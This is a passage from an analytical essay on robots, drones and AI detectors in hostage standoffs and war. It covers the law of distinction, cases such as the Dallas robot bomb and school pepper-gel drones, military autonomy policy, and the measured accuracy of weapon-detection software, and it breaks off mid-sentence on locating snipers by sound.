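Nathan Wood, who studies military ethics at the Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that the critics have misread the law, because distinction is a duty of the people who carry out an attack. Rifles, grenades and bombs can't tell a civilian from a soldier, and nobody considers them unlawful for that reason. Commanders have to know what a weapon does badly and use it accordingly. Demanding that an autonomous weapon never mistake a civilian for a combatant holds it to a standard that no other weapon meets.

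Wood illustrates this with an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians usually work inside, and the target is important enough that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms very reliably and weapons less so. The drone is likely to kill three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that using the drone is both lawful and required, since the law obliges attackers to choose the less harmful means.

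One objection is that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, while the drone singles them out. Wood answers that the drone isn't an agent and can't attack anyone in the legal sense. The commander is the attacker, and his target is the command centre whichever weapon he chooses. This answer may hold up legally, but many people will still see a difference between being singled out and shot for holding a mop and dying in an explosion.

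The argument is strong in war, at least when the alternative is a bomb. It fails in the café because police have no military advantage to weigh against the hostages' lives, and nobody is proposing to bomb the building. The alternatives are a marksman, an assault team or more negotiation. A drone likely to shoot three captives would be indefensible there, even if it would kill far fewer people than explosives. Wood himself accepts that some missions can't justify the risks of a limited system.

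Schmitt and Thurnher argue that even a system that can't tell civilians from combatants at all may be lawful if commanders confine it to places without civilians, such as a remote desert or open sea far from shipping routes. It would need limits on where it could go and probably on how long it could operate. But they also say that an anti-personnel system designed for cities must be able to make that distinction, or it is unlawful however anyone uses it.

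A hostage-taking fails this test because the gunman keeps the captives close on purpose. Even if police confined a machine to one room for ten minutes, the captives would still be in that room. Confinement might help against a sniper in a tower, but only if police were certain that everyone else had left, and they would still have to show that he was an imminent threat.

Schmitt and Thurnher also imagine a machine that would use sensor readings to estimate the chance that someone is a lawful target, and hold fire if too much doubt remained. The estimate would be lower for a person the size of a child and higher for anyone carrying a weapon, including the waiter who was forced to hold a gun. People would set the limit on doubt, and could allow more in heavy fighting than in a quiet area.

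Trabucco and Heller support a stricter option, letting a machine attack only targets that are lawful beyond question. In the café, that might mean only a person who is already shooting captives. The machine would then act too late to save the first victim, but it might save the second. Sparrow objected that enemy soldiers would stop firing whenever such a machine was nearby. In a siege that would be a very good result, although the gunman might threaten to kill someone unless police took the machine away.

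### Whether the machine has to decide

A robot doesn't have to be autonomous to have the advantage of not needing to protect itself. An officer who steers one into the café from a van down the street is in no more danger than if it were acting alone. She can wait and look again, even if that means the robot is shot first. At the ICRC meeting, some participants made the same point about war, arguing that weapons under direct remote control could provide many of the benefits claimed for autonomous ones.

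Part of Arkin's case still holds despite this reply. An operator who is physically safe can still be tired or angry, or see what she expects to see. Fear for the captives could also make her shoot too soon. Arkin notes that the dangers of drones are well documented even when a person is directly in charge.

Schmitt and Thurnher give practical reasons for taking people out of the decision. A single remotely flown aircraft can require scores of staff, an enemy can jam its radio link, and people may be too slow for future combat. The first two reasons matter much less to police, who have one building to watch and usually face someone who cannot jam a radio. Speed could matter a lot if a gunman turned his weapon on a captive.

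Even in war, by their account, a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if one under human control would do less harm to civilians, be just as likely to succeed and not put its operator at significant risk. A police officer operating a robot from a van is not at significant risk, so to justify letting the robot decide, police would need evidence that it chose the right person more reliably than she did, or that it could save a captive in the time she took to react.

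## The case for machines that report and people who decide

Supporters of a third position want machines to go where police cannot safely look, and people to make every decision to use force. Their model is an officer who steers a robot from a van. The robot can stand in a doorway for an hour while the officer works out who is who, and she is accountable if she then shoots the wrong person.

Police might fly a small drone into the café through the kitchen. Its camera shows the waiter holding a gun, and its microphone picks up the gunman ordering him to stay at the window. The operator tells the marksman, who now has good reason to treat the waiter as a captive. The operator can also ask the negotiator whether the gunman has mentioned an accomplice, or look again a minute later. The camera cannot show what happened before it arrived, but she can combine its pictures with phone calls and witnesses'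 accounts.

The position also fits the law, because a court following *Barnes v. Felix* can question a robot's operator about what she knew as easily as it can question a marksman.

This argument assumes that the operator will notice when the machine is wrong, which needs separate evidence, and that she has time to look. In the cases that supporters and critics cite, the time available ranges from a few seconds to more than four hours.

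### The robot bomb in Dallas

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army veteran, opened fire on police at a protest march in Dallas. He killed five officers, and DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016) reports that he wounded nine officers and two civilians. According to the police news site Police1, he went into El Centro College and fired from a second-floor window, killing a sergeant and wounding another officer. He was now a sniper whom police had to find, and they followed a trail of blood through the building until they cornered him in a hallway.

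By then the police had little doubt that he was the gunman, because he had fought a gun battle with officers and was still armed. EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Shooting of Police Officers, Dallas (2016)* adds that he told them he was responding to police killings of African Americans and intended to kill white people, especially white officers. He held no hostages, so the sniper attack had become a standoff with one barricaded man.

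Larry Gordon, a police negotiator, talked to Johnson for more than four hours. Gordon told the television station NBC DFW that Johnson had vowed to die, either by Gordon's bullet or his own. Police kept their distance because Johnson also claimed to have planted explosives in the building, though nobody ever found any. The negotiation gave commanders time to plan, according to Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush*.

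Police chief David Brown gave two reasons for stopping. *Dallas gunman killed by bomb robot, 'wanted to kill officers'* (Hennessy-Fiske and Wilber, 2016) reports that he described negotiations breaking down into an exchange of gunfire at a news conference that morning. Two days later he told CNN he feared Johnson "would charge us and take out many more" officers, according to *Dallas Chief Details Why Gunman was Killed with Bomb, Dismisses Critics* (Police Magazine, 2016). The two accounts are compatible, but they describe different kinds of danger. Gunfire is an immediate threat to anyone in range, whereas a charge that might come later is harder to call imminent.

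Police then fixed about a pound of explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, steered it up to a wall with Johnson on the other side and set off the charge, which killed him. It was probably the first time American police had killed someone this way. *Lethal robot marks a shift in policing tactics*, a commentary from the American research institute Brookings, stresses that officers controlled the robot with a joystick and made all the decisions. Eighteen months later, the authorities had cleared Gordon and every other officer involved.

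Dallas is weak evidence that machines help police to tell people apart, because police had already identified Johnson from the blood, the gunfire and his own words before the robot arrived. Supporters of remote control can still fairly say that the robot killed the right man and spared an assault team from walking into rifle fire.

Dallas also complicates the claim that distance gives police more time, because commanders used the robot to end the wait. Snopes' *Dallas shooting suspect killed by bomb robot* (2016) quotes Brown as saying that police "saw no other option". The Havana principles would require that there be no other option before police kill intentionally. Johnson had killed five people, was still armed and had promised to go on fighting. But he was also wounded, cornered and without a captive, so a critic could reasonably ask whether officers might have pulled back behind cover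 and kept him there. The public accounts do not settle that question.

The same method would be useless in the café. An explosion kills whoever is close enough, and the gunman has twenty people around him.

### The magnet in Sacramento

A standoff in California in June 2026 is much better evidence for the position. NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* describes how deputies tracked a wanted parolee with a record of violence to a house in Sacramento County. He ran inside and stopped answering negotiators, and the deputies feared that he was heavily armed and lying in wait.

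They flew a small drone through the house instead of going in. The pilot, Deputy Tom Lee, found the man barricaded in a dark corner of the garage, gripping a large knife and not responding to anything. Sending officers into that corner would have endangered both them and him, because a man with a knife at close range could easily have given them grounds to shoot.

The team taped a vehicle-recovery magnet to the bottom of a drone. Lee flew it to within inches of the man, the magnet snapped onto the knife, and the drone carried it out of the building. The team realised that the man was in an altered state of consciousness and had not been setting an ambush. A robotic dog then cleared debris, and a police dog went in to seize him. He needed treatment for a minor bite.

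The first pictures from the garage showed a motionless man with a knife in a dark corner, who might have been waiting to attack or might have been barely conscious. The drone let the deputies wait before deciding which was true, and then act in a way that helped them find out, since a man lying in ambush would presumably have held on to his weapon. A machine that can safely change the scene may therefore be more useful than one that only films it.

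The trick is unlikely to work often, because it needed a steel blade and a man too dazed to pull it away. If a drone flew at the shotgun in the café, the gunman would probably treat it as an attack and might shoot a hostage. The deputies also had only one person to deal with. They had learned that he was not waiting in ambush but still sent in a dog that bit him, so better information did not lead to the gentlest possible arrest.

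### Pepper gel in school corridors

Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, sells schools a drone system called Campus Guardian Angel. It is meant for use against active shooters, who usually leave police far less time than Johnson did. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* reports that at least nine schools are due to have it, five in Georgia, three in Florida and one in Colorado. The company's chief executive, Justin Marston, took the idea from the war in Ukraine and from the 2022 massacre in Uvalde, Texas, where a gunman killed 19 pupils and two teachers and police waited more than an hour before entering the classroom.

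*Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) describes drones kept in armoured boxes in school corridors. When a member of staff presses an alarm button, it alerts pilots in a control room in Austin, who fly the drones through the building using onboard cameras and detailed maps and try to reach the attacker within 15 seconds. The pilots can then flash strobes, sound sirens, spray pepper gel or ram the person at 60 miles an hour. Deltona High School in Florida, which has about 1,700 students, planned to install 39 drones.

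A person therefore chooses every target, but according to the two news reports, that person works for a private company and may be a thousand miles away. Five of the pilots learned to fly in competitive drone racing, although the response crew also includes experienced emergency dispatchers and former members of police tactical teams. Police and crew can both talk to the teachers who raised the alarm. Neither report mentions an officer who must approve each burst of gel, and 15 seconds would leave little time for approval.

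Nobody has yet used the drones against a real attacker. The company has tested them in simulations, and its pilots practise in real and simulated buildings. A closed door stops the drones until somebody opens it, although they carry lances that can break ordinary windows. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that attackers move very fast and that several teachers often press their buttons at once, so the pilots may send the drones to a place the gunman has already left.

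Curtis Lavarello, who runs a school security consultancy, told the Inquirer that pilots might go after a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the shooter, especially if the alarm was false. In a false alarm there is no attacker to find, and the only person in the corridor with a gun may be the school's own officer, running towards the place where the alarm came from.

Such a mistake does less harm with pepper gel than with a bullet, which justifies acting on weaker evidence than a marksman needs. However, if there is a gunman in the building, being blinded by the gel would keep a student from running from him or an officer from stopping him.

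The trials may never show how often this would happen. Blad cites an *Education Week* count of 13 school shootings with deaths or injuries in the United States between January and late May 2026. The country has roughly 100,000 public schools, so at that rate a group of nine schools would average centuries between such shootings. The pilots will therefore probably get nearly all their real experience from false alarms and lesser incidents.

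Those alarms could still be informative if someone recorded whom the pilots picked out each time. Florida instead plans to count violent incidents, measure response times and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. None of these would show whether the pilots could tell an attacker from a student. The state approved another $564,000 for the following school year before the drones at Deltona had their first alarm.

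### Seeing less

The best-known objections to remote force come from the American Civil Liberties Union. After Dallas, the ACLU argued that officers who act through a robot lose the all-round view, the sounds and the intuitive grasp of a scene that they would have in the room, so they are more likely to misread what is happening and use force on the wrong person. A poor radio signal makes this worse, and someone might hack the robot.

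Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought that Dallas raised no new legal issue. But he warned in *Why It's Legal for Police to Kill With a Robot* (Roberts, 2016) that using lethal robots in routine stops would reduce officers' awareness and let encounters escalate more easily. Brookings agreed that putting officers behind a camera complicates any case less clear than Dallas.

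A robot's camera may give a poor view, but that is not an argument against looking through it when police would otherwise see less. An officer standing in the Sacramento garage would have seen more than Lee could on his screen, but she would have been within reach of the knife. The deputies' realistic alternative was to wait outside, where they could not see the man at all. In the café, police already have a marksman with a view of one window, and a drone would show them the rest of the room.

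The objection to remote cameras is stronger when they are used to shoot than when they are used only to look. A camera low on a robot might show a raised arm but miss the child behind it, and the operator might not realise it. She can compensate by looking again from another angle or asking someone with a better view. The pilot of a school drone flying down a corridor has no time to do either, so he gets little benefit from being at a distance despite its disadvantages.

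### Using force more often

The ACLU's biggest concern is overuse. It expects police to use force where they would once have waited or talked, as robots become cheaper and spare officers from danger. It concedes that killing by remote control might be appropriate in extraordinary cases, but says these are far outnumbered by cases where it would be wrong. The ACLU also reported that companies were citing Dallas to sell robots designed to kill.

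Supporters can reply that Arkin's point about robots also applies to the people who steer them, since people out of danger can wait without risk to themselves. Remote control should therefore reduce shootings caused by fear, though it may increase those done for convenience. Neither side offers figures on which effect is larger. Police forces could find out by recording every time they send an armed robot, including when they don't use the weapon.

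The argument from convenience seems most persuasive for weapons that are not meant to kill. The ACLU predicts more misuse of Tasers and tear gas than of lethal robots, because police think less is at stake with the less lethal weapons and may use them in confused situations such as riots. The school drones show how the range of uses could widen. Marston told the Inquirer that the drones would not break up a schoolyard fight but could intervene if a student pulled a knife. A pilot would then have to tell the student with the knife from the one being threatened, while both were moving.

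Axon Enterprise, which makes Tasers, had already worked on similar drones that would carry them, but halted the project in 2022 after a mass resignation from its own ethics board. According to the Inquirer, the members feared that the devices would stun innocent students or that hackers would abuse them. Their objection carries some weight because the company had appointed them to judge such products. But they were making a prediction, as Lavarello is, and neither prediction has been tested, because neither company's drones have faced a real attacker.

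Brookings also argues that officers who work from behind a robot lose their connection with the people they police and come to see suspects as threats to eliminate. This may be true of routine patrols, but it is less obvious in a siege, where the alternative is often a marksman looking through a rifle scope, who also has little connection with the people in the building.

### Rules that bind police

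In the United States, the Constitution binds all police. The ACLU points out that the legal limits on force are generally the same whether an officer uses a bullet, a fist or a remote-controlled robot. The weapon matters only if it causes shocking suffering or is so unreliable that it is likely to harm others. On that reasoning, a robot bomb could be lawful in an empty hallway but unlawful in a crowded café.

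States and cities can add stricter rules. California's Assembly Bill 481 requires police to get approval from their elected governing body before they acquire or use military-style equipment, including robots. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8 to 3 on 29 November 2022 for a policy that allowed police to use potentially lethal force with robots.

The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) stated that the city's robots carried no guns and that the department had no plans to fit any. In extreme circumstances, though, a robot could carry an explosive charge to break into a building containing a violent or armed person, and to incapacitate or disorient that person. Only the chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could authorise this,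 and only to save innocent lives or prevent further loss of life.

Those limits directly address the ACLU's fear of overuse, since a patrol officer could not use the robot just for convenience. They protect hostages less, because the department specified in its statement who must approve the charge and for what purpose, but not how that person should find out who else is behind the wall.

The department issued its statement on 1 December. Five days later, after public protests, the supervisors reversed the policy. They barred the police from using robots to kill for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. Police could still use the robots for bomb disposal and other unarmed work. The vote applied only to San Francisco, so another Californian police department could still ask its own council for the power that San Francisco withdrew.

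It is less clear which of these rules would cover the school drones. The ACLU supports banning police forces from using armed aerial drones, but that ban might not cover civilian pilots working for a private company. A student hit by mistake could presumably sue, but that protection differs from a rule an officer must follow before using force.

### Rules for the armed forces

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out Directive 3000.09, the US military's detailed policy on autonomous weapons. The policy applies only to the department and its organisations, so police forces do not have to follow it. It would apply in the café only if a military unit brought the weapon.

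The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This demands less than a rule that people decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a briefing for lawmakers, explains that the directive does not require a human in the loop. A commander may assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 US government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single fixed level of judgment.

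The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. It exempts some defensive systems that attack only objects. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which it defines as those meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

This definition leaves more to the machine than one that requires a person to approve each use of force. A semi-autonomous weapon under the directive may track the target and choose when to fire. Heyns's imaginary weapon, which waits for the face of one known hostage-taker, would therefore probably count as semi-autonomous and be exempt from the senior review, although nobody would check at the moment of firing whether he had surrendered. A weapon told to shoot anyone in the café with a gun would count as autonomous,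 because a general class of targets does not qualify as a specific group. The distinction is sensible in this example, since that order would kill the waiter.

These rules may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered an updated directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. The memorandum aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI, but also requires systems to be reliable and controllable. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to warn that a rushed update could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and to ask how the new text would prevent them. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for a more modest update of the definitions.

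Congress was also considering whether to put some of the policy into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a register of failures and near misses. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought the Senate text's prospects uncertain. Both drafts concern the military, but police could adopt a similar register, which would provide the evidence about mistakes that the school trials seem unlikely to collect.

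International talks have moved more slowly. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts particular weapons in war, and its 128 parties make decisions by consensus. They ended a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient, while campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one.

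*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three that phrase was gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". Government experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted that the meeting had not produced a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

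Even a binding agreement would be part of the law of war. If a gunman took hostages in a café in Geneva, the police outside would still work under Swiss law and European human rights law.

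## How well machines detect people, weapons and shooters

All three positions depend on what sensors can detect. An autonomous weapon would act directly on a detector's output, while a police officer would use it to direct a marksman or a robot. Finding a person or a gun is much easier than working out who is a hostage. Software now finds people and guns well in clear pictures, but these are rare in a standoff.

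### From camera to alert

Suppose police get the video feed from a security camera inside the café. The software takes one frame at a time, usually shrinks it, and draws a box around each person. It then searches for weapons in or near their hands. Some detectors search the whole frame for weapons without locating people first, so police learn that there is a gun in the room but not who has it. Even when the software does locate people first, the gun may be closest to the wrong person's hand if the gunman is standing shoulder to shoulder with a captive.

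Next, the software follows people and objects across frames, often by linking each box to the one that overlaps it most in the next frame. This works while people stay apart. When two of them cross, or one passes behind a pillar, the software may swap their labels, so that a captive is tracked as the gunman. Finally, if the object persists over several frames, the software alerts somebody.

Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, describe a video surveillance system from a military academy in Bucharest. It searches the whole frame, keeps only detections with a confidence score above 0.7, and needs consistent detections across several frames before it raises an alert. In one demonstration clip, the alert came 3.2 seconds after the weapon appeared. That delay hardly matters during hours of negotiation, but it could be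 fatal if the gunman has just aimed at a captive.

Commercial systems often have people check what the software detects. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that the American company Omnilert scans footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that resemble firearms. If the software gives an object a high enough score, the company's monitoring staff review the pictures and may pass them to the school, whose officials decide whether to involve the police. The system flagged a crisp packet as a possible firearm in Baltimore County in 2025.

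Mandal, Patra and Mahant (2026), in *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning*, combine a weapon detector with a vision-language model, a program that takes in pictures and answers in words. When the detector finds a weapon, the system saves about five seconds of frames from before, during and after the detection. The model screens a few of these frames and, if they look suspicious, writes a report on what people are doing and how serious it seems. That could give a commander much more information than a box around a gun. But the researchers tested only the detector, so they don't show how often the reports are right.

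### Seventeen pixels

The amount of detail available to the software depends partly on the camera's distance, field of view and resolution. At a distance *d*, a camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a width of 2*d* × tan 30°, or about 23 metres at a distance of 20 metres. If the image is 1,920 pixels wide, each metre gets about 83 pixels, and a 20-centimetre pistol seen side-on spans about 17.

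Many detectors then discard most of that detail by shrinking the image. Dumitru and Spînu shrink theirs to 640 by 640 pixels, as do Mandal and colleagues. At that width, the pistol in the café frame would span five or six pixels, too few to tell it from a phone. At five metres, the same pistol would span about 66 pixels before shrinking and 22 afterwards.

Engineers can keep more detail by cutting the frame into tiles and searching each at full size, which takes more computing. Police can also zoom in. With a 10-degree view, the pistol would span about 110 pixels at 20 metres, but the camera would cover only a 3.5-metre width of the room. A sensible arrangement would use one wide view to track everyone and one or more narrow views to examine their hands.

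Extra pixels don't help when something blocks the view. In the café, tables and other people will hide the gunman's hands much of the time. In the dark, a camera has to use longer exposures, which blur moving hands, or amplify a weak signal, which adds speckle. Dumitru and Spînu say their system is less accurate at night without infrared sensors. Daylight reflected in the café window may hide the faces behind it from a viewer on the roof opposite. Smoke, including any from police stun grenades, scatters light and reduces contrast. Any of these conditions can hide a real gun or make a harmless object look like one.

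### The cafeteria at Antioch

Camera placement may explain why Omnilert's gun-detection software raised no alarm before a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old opened fire in the school's cafeteria, killed a 16-year-old girl and then shot himself. District officials said he was too far from the cameras, Musa reported for CNN.

The company gives a different explanation in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*. It says the software ran on about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of those was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room. The company also understood that the gunman had kept the weapon hidden until he fired.

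According to the district, the gun may have been in view but covered too few pixels for the software to detect. Omnilert says neither software nor a person watching the screen could have found it in that footage. The footage should show which account is right. A wounded student sued in May 2026. According to Matthews, the student's complaint alleges that the system was operating but failed to identify the handgun, and that Omnilert did not adequately disclose the system's limits on distance, lighting and camera placement. No court has yet established any of this.

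The case shows a gap in the usual test results, because recall covers only weapons that appear in the test pictures. If a school ran a detector with 90 percent recall on a quarter of its cameras, and a gun came into view on just one of the school's cameras, chosen at random, the school would get an alert less than a quarter of the time.

After the shooting, the same cafeteria camera did raise an alert, because police officers came in with their guns drawn. Omnilert reasonably cites this as evidence that the software was working, though the armed people it flagged were there to help.

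### Tests of weapon detectors

Dumitru and Spînu tested their weapon detector in July 2026. They started from YOLOv8, a widely used program that finds objects in a single pass over an image, and trained it on 10,041 pictures from two public collections. They then ran it on 2,191 unseen pictures, 444 of them without a weapon. Its precision was 94.3 percent and its recall 90.2 percent, so it missed nearly one weapon in ten. (Their conclusion puts the misses at about 7 percent, which doesn't match.)

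The detector has only one category, "weapon", which covers guns, knives and baseball bats. The training pictures also included people holding phones, wallets, banknotes and cards, to train the software not to label these objects as weapons. This is useful in a hostage-taking, where a captive is much more likely to be holding a phone than a gun.

About 80 percent of the test pictures contained a weapon, so precision would probably be much worse in a school, where weapons appear in far fewer images. If the test set had its proportional share of the 12,592 weapons labelled in the collections, the detector raised roughly 105 false alarms, or one for every 21 pictures. At ten frames a second, that rate would mean a false alarm about every two seconds before any further filtering. There would be fewer in an empty corridor, since many of the test pictures show objects that are easy to confuse with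 weapons.

The test pictures also came from the same two collections as the training pictures, and performance often drops on footage from elsewhere. Dumitru and Spînu found such a drop in another part of the same system, which classifies short videos as normal behaviour, fighting or vandalism. It was right on 94.3 percent of held-out clips from the collection used for training, but on only 86.7 percent of 150 clips from a separate set of real surveillance footage. In that separate set, it raised no false alarms on the 50 normal clips but missed 18 percent of the fights, mainly when the action was brief or far from the camera.

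Mandal and colleagues got lower scores in June 2026. They wanted a detector for India, where attackers often use rods and sticks, so they added 336 phone-camera pictures of these to 7,623 pictures of guns and knives. On 1,588 validation pictures, precision was 85.7 percent and recall 75.7 percent. The software found guns more reliably than knives, and knives more reliably than rods and sticks. Doubling the length of training had raised recall by eight percentage points, so some of the misses are due to short training and not to a limit of the method. But the team also used the validation pictures to choose the final model, which tends to inflate the scores.

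A box around each person is too crude when a captive is standing partly in front of a gunman, because the boxes overlap and a marksman needs to know where one body ends and the other begins. Kambhatla, Islam and Ahmed (2025), in *ArmFormer*, trained software to mark the pixels that belong to each weapon or person. They scored it by overlap, meaning the area that the software's outline shares with the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. The average score was 80.6 percent, with rifles highest at 83.9 percent and people lowest at 67.2 percent. The pictures came from Google's Open Images and a database of firearms in films, and the team had removed distracting backgrounds, so a crowded café would be harder.

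Researchers use such pictures partly because better ones are scarce. *OD-VIRAT* (2025) notes that realistic surveillance data are often unavailable, and provides two sets of footage from ten scenes, filmed from a considerable height and distance. Footage of real hostage-takings with every person correctly labelled would be even scarcer.

In September 2025, *Confidence Aware SSD Ensemble with Weighted Boxes Fusion for Weapon Detection* reported that multimodal models, which handle both pictures and text, were good at reasoning about images but still lagged behind dedicated detectors at locating objects. These general-purpose models might yet do better than specialised detectors, because they can consider the whole scene. In October 2025, *Frugal Federated Learning for Violence Detection* tested vision-language models on surveillance videos without extra training. The models recognised violence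 well in one collection and less well in another.

Those results are already old. The models in the October test included small ones with seven or eight billion parameters, and YOLOv8 dates from 2023. None of these tests shows what the much stronger models of late 2026 can do, so 90 percent recall is not necessarily the limit. A useful new test would run a current model on uncut footage from ordinary security cameras, most of it without weapons, and count its errors per person and per hour.

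### One gunman and twenty captives

Before the gunman in the café gives the waiter the second gun, 20 unarmed captives and one armed man are in view. This example assumes that the detector has the 90.2 percent recall found in the July test. The test did not measure errors per person, so the example also assumes that the detector wrongly flags an unarmed person 2 percent of the time.

To be fully right, the software must flag the gunman and none of the 20 captives. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.902 × 0.98²⁰, or about 60 percent. A 2 percent error rate has this large an effect because the software can make the error on each of the 20 captives. If the rate were 5 percent, the probability would drop to 32 percent, and if it were 0.5 percent, it would rise to 82 percent.

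In practice, the software would check each person more than once. If it flags someone only when it detects a weapon in at least two of three checks, and the errors in each check are unrelated, the chance of a fully correct result rises from 60 to 95 percent. But some errors have a lasting cause, such as a black umbrella that resembles a rifle from every angle. The table's last column assumes that half of the errors are of this kind, so 1 percent of captives set off the detector in every check and 4.9 percent of gunmen never do.

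| Whom the software flags | One look | Two of three looks, unrelated errors | Two of three looks, half the errors lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gunman only | 60% | 95% | 77% |
| The gunman and at least one captive | 30% | 2% | 18% |
| Nobody | 7% | 3% | 5% |
| One or more captives but not the gunman | 3% | under 1% | 1% |

A second camera across the room may help more than further images from the first, because it might show the umbrella's handle.

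Dumitru and Spînu give examples of both kinds of error. Their fire detector raised false alarms on 13 of 25 harmless videos when a single frame could trigger it. After they required several frames to agree and added other filters, it raised a false alarm on only one and still caught 23 of 24 real fires. Their number-plate reader improved less. Combining frames increased the number of plates it read correctly from 22 to 27 out of 33, but voting could not correct the other six because the reader misread them in almost every frame, for example by confusing a 5 with an S.

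### Heat and radio waves

Thermal cameras record heat instead of reflected light, so they work in complete darkness and often through thin smoke. They are less useful in hot surroundings, where people stand out less from the background. Ordinary window glass blocks most of the infrared radiation they rely on. From the roof opposite, a thermal camera would mostly show how warm the café's window is, so police would need to get a camera inside.

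In *DEF-YOLO*, Bhardwaj, Ramamoorthy and Goyal (2025) used thermal images to look for weapons under clothing. They photographed 25 volunteers who had hidden guns, knives, cleavers or scissors on their bodies, standing and sitting, from the front, back and side. They kept 600 of the 6,000 images for testing. The software scored 98.4 percent on mean average precision, which averages precision over all levels of recall and then over the types of weapon.

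That score is impressive, but the researchers do not say whether the same volunteers appear in both the training and the test images. They also tested the method on a public collection of terahertz images, which use a different kind of radiation and have low resolution. It scored 66.6 percent on those, still better than every rival they tested. Thermal detection depends on a temperature difference between the weapon and the body. The researchers suggest increasing it by having people walk through a temperature-controlled area, which is practical at an airport but not in a siege.

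Radio waves pass through many walls, and reflections from a moving body can reveal that someone is behind one. This could be very useful when police need to know whether a person barricaded in a flat is alone. It would be less useful in the café, where police already know that the room is full. Wi-Fi at 2.4 gigahertz has a wavelength of about 12 centimetres, which is too long to give a sharp outline of a pistol, so software has to learn the pattern of reflections a gun tends to produce.

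CurvePoint, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, has tried to use Wi-Fi to detect concealed weapons in schools. Its devices send signals towards a school entrance and measure how they bounce off people and pass through bags, according to StateScoop's *New gun-detection system uses Wi-Fi to sense concealed weapons*. The company says the system can also sense people behind a wall. Its chief executive, Skip Smith, promised the first schools 95 percent accuracy and thought the false-positive rate was below 4 percent. Nobody had independently audited those figures, and Chad Marlow of the ACLU challenged the company to pay for an outside evaluation.

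Even if the company had met both targets, a school with 1,000 pupils could have had up to 40 false alarms every morning. The system fell short of the targets at Hempfield Area High School, where CBS News' *How AI technology could help Pittsburgh-area schools enhance security* had covered its installation. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reported in November that the school had switched the system off after it kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much."

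Smith replied that Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges" for the unreliable results. It is fair to call Hempfield a test site, and the district will get its money back. But the errors came from objects that pupils carry every day, so a school entrance was exactly the environment the system had to work in. A café full of chairs, cutlery and metal counters would be no easier.

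Other scanners have had successes. Education Week (2026) reports that Nashville police arrested a 17-year-old pupil on 6 March after an AI detector identified a loaded handgun in his backpack. The case shows that such a system can detect a real gun before anyone fires it, but one correct detection can't establish an error rate.

### Locating a sniper by sound

A camera is of limited use against a sniper until police know where to point it. Microphones cover every direction at once, and a rifle shot usually produces two sounds they can detect.

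A rifle shot can make two sounds. One is the muzzle blast, caused by hot gas leaving the barrel. It travels at the speed of sound, about 343 metres a second, and lasts 3 to 5 milliseconds, according to *Gunshot Airborne Surveillance with Rotary Wing UAV-Embedded Microphone Array*. The other is a sharp crack lasting about a fifth of a millisecond, caused by the shock wave that trails a faster-than-sound bullet, much like the wake of a boat.

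The shock wave forms a cone with the bullet at its tip. *Short-Term Entropy of Signal Energy Used for Effective Detecting of Weak Gunshots* gives the angle between the cone and the bullet's path as arcsin(*c*/*v*), where *c* is the speed of sound and *v* is the speed of the bullet. At 850 metres a second, the angle is about 24 degrees. The shock wave, heard as a crack, therefore reaches a listener from a point on the bullet's path that may be far from the rifle. *Why Did the Earwitnesses to the John F. Kennedy Assassination Not Agree* uses the two sources of sound, the rifle and the bullet's path, to help explain why people who heard the same shots disagreed about where the gunman was.

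What confuses a witness can help a computer. Close to the bullet's path, the crack arrives almost with the bullet, and the muzzle blast follows later. If the gap between them is *t*, the distance to the rifle is approximately:

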